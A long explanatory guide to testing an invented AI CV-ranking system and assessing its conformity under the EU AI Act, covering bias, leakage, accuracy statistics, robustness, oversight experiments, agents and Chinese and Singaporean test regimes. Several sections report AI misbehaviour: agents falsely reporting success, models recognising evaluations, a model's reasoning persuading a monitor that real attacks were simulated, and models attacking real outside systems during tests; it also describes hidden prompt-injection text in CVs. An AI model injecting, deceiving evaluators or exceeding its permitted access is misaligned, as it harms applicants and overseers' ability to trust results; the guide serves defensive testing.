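Data can still reveal a person's sex, age or ethnicity after names are removed. A women's football club, a career break or a school can act as a proxy, which is information that stands in for the missing trait. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) points out that researchers have repeatedly found biases related to sensitive traits in systems whose training data didn't include those traits.

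To look for proxies, the company can train a small separate model to predict applicants' sex from the CVs that the ranker receives. If half the applicants are women, random guessing is right 50% of the time, so 82% accuracy would show that the CVs still reveal sex, though not that the ranker uses the information. The company can then run an ablation test, removing one suspected proxy at a time and scoring the CVs again with the ranker. If deleting the names of sports clubs raises women's scores, the ranker was using those names as a proxy for sex.

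Some proxies are also relevant to the job. Years of experience reveal age, for example, but an employer may need an experienced accountant. For each proxy, the company should record whether the job requires the information and whether less revealing information would do, such as a yes-or-no answer to "Do you have at least five years' experience?"

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences the model, which inflates the test results. It is common in research. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields as of May 2024.

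Roth measured which kinds of mistake distort test results most by comparing the AUC of correct and faulty procedures on the same datasets. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Choosing among models by their test results raised the apparent AUC by 0.040 on average, and picking the best of several random starting points raised it by 0.045. Textbooks emphasise the mistake of calculating the scale of the inputs from all the data instead of the training data alone, but this changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. Copies of test records in the training data could add more than 0.07 in extreme cases. The study covered data in tables, typically with about 1,900 rows, so the figures may not apply to a model that reads CVs. Still, an assessor with limited time should probably check first how often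 the team consulted the test data.

The Act defines "validation data" as data for tuning a system and "testing data" as data for evaluating it independently. A team that uses its test results to choose between versions is therefore using the test set as validation data, and it needs a new test set.

Repeat applicants are a less obvious source of leakage. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) describes "subject leakage", in which the same individuals appear in both training and test data. Suppose 200 of the ranker's 1,000 test CVs come from people whose older CVs were in the training data. The ranker agrees with the panel on 196 of those and on 704 of the other 800. Its overall agreement is exactly 90%, but its agreement for new people is only 88%. The company should put all of a person's CVs on the same side of the split and search for near-copies.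 It should also train on older applications and test on newer ones, because a random split hides changes in the job market.

### Testing for bias when the data are sensitive

To find out whether a ranker disadvantages an ethnic group, a tester usually needs to know who belongs to it. But the GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that age and sex are not special categories. The invented company can therefore test for differences by these two characteristics under the ordinary rules on personal data.

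For the special categories, the permission to test for bias now stands in Article 4a, which the European Union's 2026 amendment created. The use must be strictly necessary, and the provider of a high-risk system must meet all of these conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit re-use, with state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
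3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why others wouldn't do.

These conditions apply in addition to the GDPR. They also bind deployers and providers of other AI systems, though the article doesn't require them to look for bias. The article already applies, so the invented company can start before its other duties begin in December 2027. Older guidance may differ, since AESIA told Spanish firms in 2025 that they couldn't yet use the earlier version of the rule.

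The permission covers only bias testing. If the company used applicants' ethnicity to correct its ranker and then again for marketing, it would break both laws, according to *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024), which discusses a similar recruitment case. Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* reports that the wider permission was a central concern in the EU data protection authorities' opinion on the draft amendment.

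Two of the conditions make checking harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop an employer from sending applicants' ethnicity to the invented company, and the company from giving it to an outside auditor. The employer could run the test itself, and an auditor could supply the code and receive only the totals. Because the data must be deleted, nobody can repeat the calculation later, so the company should keep the code, the totals and the deletion record. Joint guidelines from the Commission and the European Data Protection Board should cover bias detection, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, and may clarify some of this.

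The company must consider the alternatives first, but each has a weakness:

| Alternative | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised records | Differences between groups, if the group label survives | A detailed CV can identify a person even without a name |
| Invented CVs with different names | Whether names affect the ranking | They miss differences in real careers and schooling |
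| Guessing ethnicity from names or postcodes | A rough estimate for a large group | Guesses are often wrong, and inferred ethnicity is itself sensitive data |
| Volunteers who state their ethnicity | Results based on people's own answers | Volunteers may differ from other applicants, and their answers are still sensitive data |
| Software that searches for groups with unusual results | Unexpected patterns, without demographic data | A person must work out who is in each group, and the search can miss a group whose members have little else in common |

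The Dutch audit used the last of these methods. The invented company could sensibly test age and sex directly, then use invented CVs, and turn to real data on ethnicity if those tests leave a serious question open. It should record why each earlier method was not enough, because Article 4a requires that explanation. Measuring unequal outcomes is a separate problem, for which New York City's bias audits use a set formula.

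### Models whose training data nobody will show

Many providers build on another company's general-purpose model. Suppose the hypothetical ranker uses one to read the CVs. Its provider is still responsible for the finished system's compliance, but can't inspect the model's training data.

Punzi and colleagues explain that the model's maker has to give its customers only a general description of the model, its development and the origin of its data. Only the authorities receive the fuller file, which includes the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models adds a standard form but largely keeps the same division between what customers and authorities receive.

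The rest has to come from a contract. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement in which the supplier and the provider of the high-risk system specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. The European Commission is supposed to recommend model terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet published any. The invented company should at least ask for the model's known limitations, the date of its newest training data, notice before it changes, and confirmation that the supplier permits its use in hiring.

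The company can replace some of the missing evidence with its own tests. It can remove parts of a CV to see how the score changes, compare results across languages and groups, and keep the exact prompts it used. If it can download the model, it can also examine which words influence a score. It should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. It should test with unpublished CVs written after the model's training ended, because older public ones may have been in the training data.

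If the company only writes prompts and trains nothing itself, Article 10(6) may limit its data duties to the test data. However, that provision covers systems developed without training a model, and an authority could object that someone trained the model the company uses. In either case, tests of the model's behaviour can't show that its maker obtained the training data lawfully or that the model is fair to groups missing from the tests. If the supplier won't answer questions about a serious risk, the company may have to choose another model or not use this one for the scoring.

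## Tests of the finished system before release

The last tests before release cover the product that customers will use. For the invented CV ranker, this includes the software that reads uploaded files, the cut-off that turns a score into a recommendation, and the screen that a recruiter sees. A model can do well on clean text and still fail in a product whose file reader scrambles two-column CVs. Vadlamani and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks often measure one model on its own and so miss faults in data collection and in the links between components.

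The tester follows the dated test plan and tests the version that the developers froze at handover. Accuracy, robustness, security and human oversight each need a different kind of test.

### Accuracy, and how much a sample can prove

To measure accuracy, the tester draws 1,000 recent applications that the developers have never seen and uploads the original files as a customer would. The panel of recruiters judges the same CVs without seeing the ranker's recommendations.

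Suppose the ranker agrees with the panel on 920 CVs. The measured rate is 92%, but another 1,000 CVs would probably give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates that fit the result. The Wilson interval suits pass rates because it also works for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If p is the measured rate, n is the number of CVs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two limits are:

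[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 920 of 1,000, the limits are about 90.2% and 93.5%. The whole range is above 90%, so the ranker meets the criterion. Two other results from the same test are less clear:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Criterion | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all applicants | 920 of 1,000 (92%) | 90.2% to 93.5% | At least 90% | Met |
| Agreement, applicants over 55 | 43 of 50 (86%) | 74% to 93% | At least 90% | Not settled |
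| Suitable applicants missed | 32 of 400 (8%) | 5.7% to 11.1% | At most 10% | Not settled |

For applicants over 55, 50 CVs are too few to tell whether the ranker passes or fails. If it got the same 86% right on 500 CVs (430 of them), the interval would be about 83% to 89% and the ranker would clearly fail for this group.

The third result would pass if the company looked only at the measured 8%, so the test plan should state whether the measured figure or the whole interval has to meet the criterion. Vadlamani and colleagues favour the stricter option, the whole interval, in principle, because they want auditors to estimate the risk that a system breaks a requirement, not just compare one score with a threshold.

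The main choice is how to draw the sample. A random sample reflects the real mix of applicants but contains few people from small groups. The tester can include extra CVs from a small group, such as older applicants, and then weight that group by its true share of applicants when calculating the overall figure.

Testers often mistakenly treat related CVs as independent. If the 1,000 CVs come from 20 vacancies, with 50 applicants each, misreading one job advertisement could spoil 50 results. Even a small correlation of 0.05 between results for the same vacancy would reduce the sample to the equivalent of 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 290 independent CVs. The interval for 92% would then be roughly 88% to 95%, so the system would no longer clearly meet the 90% criterion. Taking a few CVs from each of many vacancies is better.

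A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. For example, the tester might submit 300 CVs from people who lack a licence that the job requires, and the ranker might recommend none of them. If the ranker's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. If customers receive 100,000 such applications a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 wrong recommendations. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95% confidence after n trials without a failure is 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

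### Robustness to ordinary problems

Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings are imperfect. The tester changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the result stays the same. Under the control matrix for the ranker, the company converts 500 CVs into five layouts each and allows the recommendation to change for at most 2% of CVs. It could also scan some CVs at a slight angle, misspell job titles or remove a date.

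The company has to choose realistic variations, for example by looking at files that customers have trouble uploading. It also has to decide whether to count files or CVs. If the 2,500 converted files produce 40 changed recommendations, each for a different person, the changes affect 1.6% of the files but 8% of the CVs. The ranker fails because the criterion refers to CVs, but a report that gave only the first figure would make it appear to pass. If 35 of the 40 changes came from one layout, the company would also know what to repair.

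Robustness tests often leave out failures of the product's own components. For a system that ranks applicants, the tester should switch off the file reader and check that the system reports an error. This is safer than scoring an empty page and putting the applicant last, because nobody would notice that mistake.

### Security against deliberate attacks

A security test checks what happens when someone deliberately tries to make the system fail. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions attacks on training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information. The company should first write down who might attack its ranker and why. An applicant might paste the whole job advertisement into a CV in white text, which a recruiter can't see but the software reads. A customer might try to open another customer's applications. Someone with access to feedback data could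 add false hiring decisions before the next round of training.

The testers then attempt these attacks, record which ones work, and give the developers the list. The report should state how much access and time the testers had along with their findings, because two specialists with the technical documentation and ten days will usually find more than outsiders with an afternoon.

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to attacks because it assumes that trials resemble future use, whereas an attacker searches for an input that works and then repeats it. After 300 failed attacks, a tester can't conclude that 99% of attackers will fail.

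A typical failure is to block the specific attack found in testing without fixing the underlying weakness. If the company blocks only white text, for example, applicants can switch to very small grey text. A different tester should therefore attack the repaired version with new methods. The company could address this weakness by making the ranker read only the text a person would see on the page.

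### Whether people catch the system's mistakes

Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Testers can easily check that an override button works, but they need an experiment to find out whether recruiters use it when they should.

In the experiment, the tester plants wrong outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch. The invented company could do this with old applications for closed vacancies, so that the planted mistakes harm nobody:

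1. An independent panel judges 600 CVs.
2. The tester sets the ranker's recommendation to match the panel's judgment for 540 of them. For the other 60, which come from suitable applicants, the tester plants a recommendation to reject.
3. Twelve recruiters each review 50 CVs, including five with planted mistakes. They use the normal screen and have the normal amount of time, and they don't know how many recommendations are wrong.
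4. Twelve other recruiters review the same CVs without any recommendation.

Suppose the first group catches 33 of the 60 mistakes, or 55%, while the second group accepts 48 of the same 60 applicants, or 80%. The difference suggests that the ranker's advice led recruiters to reject people they would otherwise have accepted. The sample is small, though, so the interval around 55% runs from about 42% to 67%, and it would be wider if a few careless recruiters accounted for most of the misses.

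The tester must also count the correct recommendations that recruiters reversed. A recruiter who reversed every recommendation would catch all the planted mistakes but would be useless as a control. If the first group reversed 81 of the 540 correct recommendations, or 15%, the company would have to weigh those reversals against the mistakes the group caught.

The hardest choice is how many mistakes to plant and how obvious to make them. People probably look harder when one recommendation in ten is wrong than when one in a hundred is, so the experiment may overstate how much they catch in ordinary work. Vadlamani and colleagues note that there are no good benchmarks for how people and AI systems work together, so the company has to set its own pass mark. It could require recruiters using the ranker to catch nearly as many unsuitable rejections as recruiters working without it.

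Tests that use planted errors commonly fail because somebody announces them. If a manager tells recruiters to watch for planted errors this week, the result only shows how they work when they expect a test. The company can instead tell staff that such checks happen from time to time, without saying when.

### Language models give varying answers

A system built on a large language model may give different answers to the same input. If the ranker wrongly rejects a particular applicant in one run out of ten, a single run will miss the fault 90% of the time, and five runs will miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The tester should run each CV several times with the settings that customers will have, and report how many applicants get a different recommendation between runs. Repeated runs measure this variation but don't add people to the sample, so five runs of 1,000 CVs are still a test on 1,000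 applicants.

Free text is harder to grade. If the ranker also writes a short summary of each CV, someone has to decide whether thousands of summaries are accurate. Many testers give this work to a second language model, often called an "LLM judge". Before relying on the judge, the tester has to validate it by having people grade a sample of the same summaries without seeing the judge's grades.

The tester needs two error rates from this comparison. Suppose the grader misses half of the bad summaries and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. In the full test it flags 4% of all summaries. If x is the true share of bad summaries, then:

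0.5x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.04

This gives an x of about 6%. The system would therefore appear to meet a criterion of at most 5% bad summaries when it probably doesn't. As with the recruiters' labels, overall agreement (here about 96%) would hide the problem. The sample that people check should contain enough bad summaries for the tester to estimate how many the grader misses. Where a summary only repeats facts, such as the dates of a job, a simple program that compares it with the CV may be cheaper and more reliable.

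If the ranker uses a language model, the hidden text in a CV can also contain instructions, such as an order to give the applicant the highest score, and the model may follow them. Testers should put such instructions in CVs, attached letters and any web pages that the system opens. They should also ask the system directly for things it must not reveal. In 2026, IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, held a contest in which people attacked simulated applications. It found that simple prompts, including one that just asked for the application's own hidden instructions, could extract protected data from applications with weak security.

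### Agents and tasks with many steps

An agent carries out a series of steps by itself. A recruitment agent, for example, might read a CV, check a recruiter's calendar, book an interview and email the applicant. Small error rates add up over such tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and the agent can't correct them, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake about 61% of the time.

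The tester should check the result in the calendar or mailbox, because an agent may report success without having achieved it. The tester should also check the agent's steps. An agent could book the right interview after opening another applicant's medical records, and a test of the outcome alone would count this as a pass. The company therefore needs logs of every file, tool and message the agent used, and a list of actions that count as failures whatever the outcome.

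Some test tasks should have no permitted solution. For example, the tester could ask the agent to book an interview on a day when every recruiter is busy, without allowing it to move other meetings. The agent should stop and tell someone. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's models attacked real outside systems while trying to solve test exercises. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. It has since added one to its pre-release tests.

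Pre-release test results go out of date sooner for agents, because their tools and behaviour keep changing. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) compared thirteen audit and assurance frameworks and found that they centred on documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents need. They propose turning each requirement into an automated check that runs repeatedly. This method scored well on a benchmark that they also designed. Even if agents do need continuous checks, somebody has to decide what each check should measure, and retesting after release requires pre-release results for comparison.

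### What testers learned in Singapore

Much published testing covers general-purpose models rather than the products companies build on them. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, tested the products. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the pilot's design. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, paired companies that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or due to go live, and had to use at least one language model or a model that also handles images or sound. An outside firm had to test the application itself, and the pilot excluded checks on whether the company followed its own procedures.

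Seventeen companies and 16 testing firms took part, from Singapore and eight other places. Twelve of the applications served the companies' own staff, and five served outside users. In most cases a person checked or approved the output.

The AI Verify Foundation reports that deciding what to test was difficult. Most companies were interested in accuracy and robustness, in rules specific to their use, and in harmful content. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Nobody had a suitable test set, so people and AI tools had to produce realistic cases, unusual cases and attacks. Human review and LLM judges were the two most popular ways to mark results. The foundation considers LLM judges necessary because people can't review everything, but it wants human experts to calibrate them.

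The pilot also found that testing only the final output may not be enough. A tester of the ranker could save the text the file reader extracts, the facts the model finds in it, and the final score. If an applicant with ten years' experience gets a low score, these records would show whether the file reader lost a page or the model failed to extract the experience from the text.

These findings show what practitioners chose to do, not which methods find the most faults. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) nevertheless draws on the pilot, as well as on comments from more than 60 companies. The kit is voluntary and, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, covers four common risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A CV ranker could pass tests for all four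 and still treat women unfairly, so a company would have to add its own tests for bias.

The pilot became a continuing programme in July 2025 (*Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). Its published cases, listed by AI Verify Foundation, include one close to the invented example, a recruitment application by the company impress.ai, which worked with the testing firm Asenion. *AI Agents*, from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), describes a four-month trial with Google of agents that operate a computer. Government AI safety institutes from several countries jointly tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats (Singapore AISI, *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*). Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and adversarial testing for generative AI. EnterpriseSG,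 the government agency that announced it, expects the standard to make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

### Open criteria in the EU and fixed ones in China

Under the AI Act, the invented company chooses its own test set, sample size and threshold, and has to defend them. In China, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 fixes many of these numbers for generative AI services. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English translation as SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It grew out of TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a technical document that older guides still cite as TC260-003.

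The standard lists 31 types of risk in a service's training data and output. They include subversion of state power, discrimination, violations of privacy and intellectual property, and seriously inaccurate content in sensitive services such as medical information. The provider builds banks of test questions and samples from them:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
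| Does the output avoid all 31 risks? | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for human review and at least 1,000 for automated review | At least 90% of answers |
| Does the model refuse what it should refuse? | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does the model answer what it should answer? | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test exists because a model could avoid forbidden content by refusing every sensitive question. The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. The provider must update all the banks at least once a month. Only the 90% pass mark is in the main text of the standard. The bank sizes, samples and refusal rates have less weight because they are in an appendix of reference methods.

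Fixed numbers make providers easier to compare and stop them from choosing an easy threshold after seeing their results. But they don't remove sampling error. A model that passes with exactly 900 good answers out of 1,000 has a confidence interval of about 88% to 92%, so its true rate may well be below the pass mark. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A 2,000-question bank needs only 50 questions on age discrimination (2.5%), for example, so a model could fail all of them and still pass comfortably.

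China's 90% requirement applies to the model's output before filtering, which is almost the opposite of the Singapore approach. A service with a weak model and an excellent filter would fail, even though its users might rarely see harmful content. The test does show what would happen if the filter broke. Testing both the model and the finished product would be more informative than testing either alone.

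Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated SAMR and SAC's text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. Under the EU's open criteria, each provider chooses its own test, so customers learn little from comparing two providers' figures.

### When a model recognises the test

A test predicts how a system will behave in use only if the system behaves the same way during the test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars as an example of a manipulated test, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only then. Engineers programmed the cars to deceive, but a language model may recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to.

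*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, a new model considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

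A CV ranker could detect a test from a clue as simple as an applicant called "Test Person 17". The company should use ordinary file names, real job advertisements and plausible career histories. It can also run the same CVs twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If the ranker treats men and women equally only when the signs are present, the company has found both a bias and a reason to distrust its earlier results. Matching results are reassuring, though the model may have detected clues that the tester left in both versions.

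Evaluators should count bad behaviour even when the model has written that the situation isn't real, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends. In the paper's simulated tests, a model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic at first accepted its models' written explanations that they had believed they were in a simulation, but later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. To check, its researchers edited the evidence one model saw and ran it again from the same point. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

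An automated reviewer can accept these explanations too. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the most worrying case, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated. A grader that checks an agent's actions should therefore judge the actions alone before it reads the agent's reasons for them.

### When the test reaches the real world

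Tests of agents can cause harm. In all four incidents that Anthropic described, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. An outside partner had built the tests. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records and missed one of the incidents, and later searched about 481 million. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions a similar case at OpenAI, and the UK institute also had one.

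Before the test starts, the tester should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails, because a sentence in the instructions does not isolate the environment. The environment should contain no real passwords, payment details or personal data that the test doesn't need. Under the standard in AISI (2026), a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

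After its incident, the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes the institute made before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their surroundings. The same measures make sense on a smaller scale. If the invented company tests an agent that emails rejections, some of its 500 made-up applicants might have real people's addresses. The company should send all test mail to a closed mailbox and make sure someone can stop the run at once.

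Broken isolation also makes test scores unreliable. An agent with an unplanned internet connection may find an answer online that it couldn't have worked out, or do worse because it strays from the task. The company should discard those scores but keep the logs as evidence of what the agent did.

### Testing on real applicants

Some faults appear only with real users. Article 60 of the AI Act lets a provider test a system with a listed high-risk use in real conditions before it goes on sale. The provider must submit a test plan for approval to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law doesn't allow this. The provider must also register the test, which may last up to six months and can be extended once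 for another six.

Participants must normally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time and ask for their personal data to be deleted. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. The provider must report serious incidents and remains liable for damage.

The invented company could start with two employers and let the ranker score applicants without showing recruiters the results. Recruiters would decide as usual, and the company would then compare their decisions with the ranker's recommendations. This would test accuracy on current applicants at little risk to them. It couldn't show how the ranker affects recruiters, so a second stage would have to display the recommendations. With enough applicants, the company could also compare selection rates between groups, though New York City has its own rules for impact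 ratios.

Consent is a weak point in hiring because applicants may worry that refusing will hurt their chances. The employer should therefore offer an equally good route without the ranker and keep recruiters from knowing who refused. The people who agree may also differ from those who don't. If 600 of 2,000 applicants refuse, and most of them are over 55, the test will again provide little evidence about older applicants.

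Reversing a decision is harder still, because an employer can't give a rejected applicant a job that someone else has already started. During the second stage, the employer should therefore not reject anyone or fill the vacancy until a recruiter who hasn't seen the ranking has read the CVs.

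## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Even with good test results, the invented company must complete a conformity assessment before it can sell its CV ranker in the EU. The assessment covers the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15). *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the Act borrows here from product safety rules, unlike the EU's data protection and platform laws. A maker of hiring software therefore goes through much the same steps as a maker of lifts or toys.

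### Which procedure applies

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out three routes. A provider of a high-risk system can find its own by asking these questions in order:

1. Is the system high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device or a toy? If so, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, even if the system also has a listed use.
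2. Is it a listed biometric system, for example one that identifies people in a crowd by their faces? If so, the provider may assess the system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
3. Does it have another listed use, under points 2 to 8 of Annex III? These points include education, hiring, credit and law enforcement. The provider then uses "internal control", which means that it assesses the system itself.

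Hiring is in point 4, so the invented company uses internal control. It may still pay an outside expert to review its work. The expert's report could be useful evidence, but it has no special status under the Act.

High-risk systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III do not need third-party assessment, although a certification body claimed in slides from July 2026 that every high-risk system does. The mistake may come from the third-party condition in Article 6(1), which only helps to classify AI in regulated products and does not apply to hiring or credit.

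Whether a provider of a biometric system needs a notified body depends on which standards the Commission has accepted and whether the provider has applied them in full. A provider that has applied only part of a standard must go to a notified body. If the Commission has accepted a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part. By October 2026 the Commission had accepted only one standard under the Act, on quality management, so a biometric provider that had to choose a route now would need a notified body. If this has not changed by December 2027, every provider of a listed biometric system will need one.

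### AI inside regulated products

For software that reads X-rays, the notified body that medical-device law usually requires will also check the AI Act's requirements. The older wording of this part of Article 43 applied only some of the Act's rules on examining technical documentation. In July 2026, the European Union rewrote it to also require an assessment of the manufacturer's quality management system, followed by periodic audits. The Commission's AI Act website kept the old text after the amendment, with a warning, so it may not show the current version.

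Some product laws, such as EU toy law, let a manufacturer avoid a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The amendment confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds a high-risk AI system, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A toy maker that has followed every toy standard would still need a notified body if, say, no standard on data quality existed yet.

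Notified bodies that already work under product law may also check the AI requirements if the authorities have assessed their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The introduction to the amendment describes their temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article sets only the application deadline. The difference could matter because the requirements for products start on 2 August 2028, after the 18 months end. A manufacturer should ask its notified body whether it has applied, rather than assume that an existing medical-device designation will be enough.

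### Internal control, step by step

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure, which is very short. The provider checks three things:

- that its quality management system meets Article 17;
- that the technical documentation shows that the system meets the requirements;
- that the way it designed and built the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after release, match the documentation.

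Annex VI doesn't specify who in the company should carry out the assessment, how long it should take or how many records to check, so the head of data science could lawfully approve her own work. It would be better to appoint someone from outside the development team who can refuse to approve the release. AESIA has written a longer guide to the procedure for companies in Spain's AI sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop systems under an authority's supervision.

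Suppose the invented company appoints its head of compliance to check the technical documentation. She picks 40 factual statements and looks for the evidence behind each. One statement is that the ranker agreed with the recruiters on 920 of 1,000 CVs, so she asks for the signed test report, the list of CVs and the version number. The report is for version 4.1, but the company is about to sell version 4.2. The developers tell her that only the colour of a button has changed. She compares the code of the two versions and finds that somebody also updated the file reader, so the company has to repeat the accuracy and layout tests.

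She also has to deal with the inconclusive result on missed applicants. The measured rate of 8% was under the company's 10% limit, but the top of the confidence interval was not. If the rate stayed at 8%, the company would need about 870 suitable applicants in its sample to bring the upper end below 10%. With 40% of applicants suitable, the recruiters would have to judge roughly 2,200 CVs, which may take several weeks of work. Under internal control, no outsider will require this before the ranker goes on sale.

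### The technical documentation

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must write it before release and keep it up to date. For the invented ranker, it might look like this:

| What Annex IV requires | What the ranker's file contains |
|---|---|
| General description | Intended purpose, version, pictures of the recruiter's screen, instructions for employers |
| Design and development | Reasons for the main design choices, the language model the company bought, the origin of the 60,000 old applications, oversight and security measures |
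| Testing | Metrics, test logs, and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed |
| Capabilities and limits | Accuracy for particular groups, including the unsettled result for applicants over 55 |
| Suitability of the metrics | Why the company chose 90% agreement and a separate limit on missed applicants |
| Risk management | The 24 numbered risks, with the control and test for each |
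| Changes | What the company altered in each version, and why |
| Standards | The standards it applied, or a description of what it did instead |
| Final documents | A copy of the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring after release |

The file isn't public, and customers have no general right to see it. The authorities read it, as does the notified body on the other routes. The European Union's amendment requires the file to give them the necessary information "in a clear and comprehensive form". A folder of 3,000 unsorted documents would not meet that requirement, even if it contained the right test report.

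Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce. The amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized. Notified bodies must accept the form. It simplifies how a company presents its evidence, but the company still has to run the tests.

Technical documentation often goes wrong because someone writes it from memory at the end of development. The signs are test reports that all have the same date, design decisions recorded without the rejected alternatives, and a risk assessment that lists only risks the team has already addressed. An assessor can compare the file with the development team's messages and version history. If engineers spent March arguing about career breaks and the risk assessment doesn't mention them, the assessor should ask why.

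### Declaration, CE marking, registration and records

If the assessment succeeds, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47. The declaration identifies the system, the provider and the person signing, lists any harmonised standards used, and states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. Because the ranker processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with EU data protection law. Whoever signs should therefore know whether the company had a legal basis for training on old applications, which can't be determined from accuracy results.

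The company then adds the CE marking. For software, the marking can be digital if users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. The Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines it as a marking by which the provider indicates that the system conforms. It is therefore the company's own statement rather than an authority's approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE". An employer that sees no number next to the ranker's marking can tell that the provider assessed the product itself.

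Before release, the company must also register itself and the ranker in the EU database. Anyone can search most of the entries, which include the intended purpose, a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Public authorities that use a listed system must also register their use. Private employers don't have to, so a rejected applicant can't use the database to find out which of them use the ranker.

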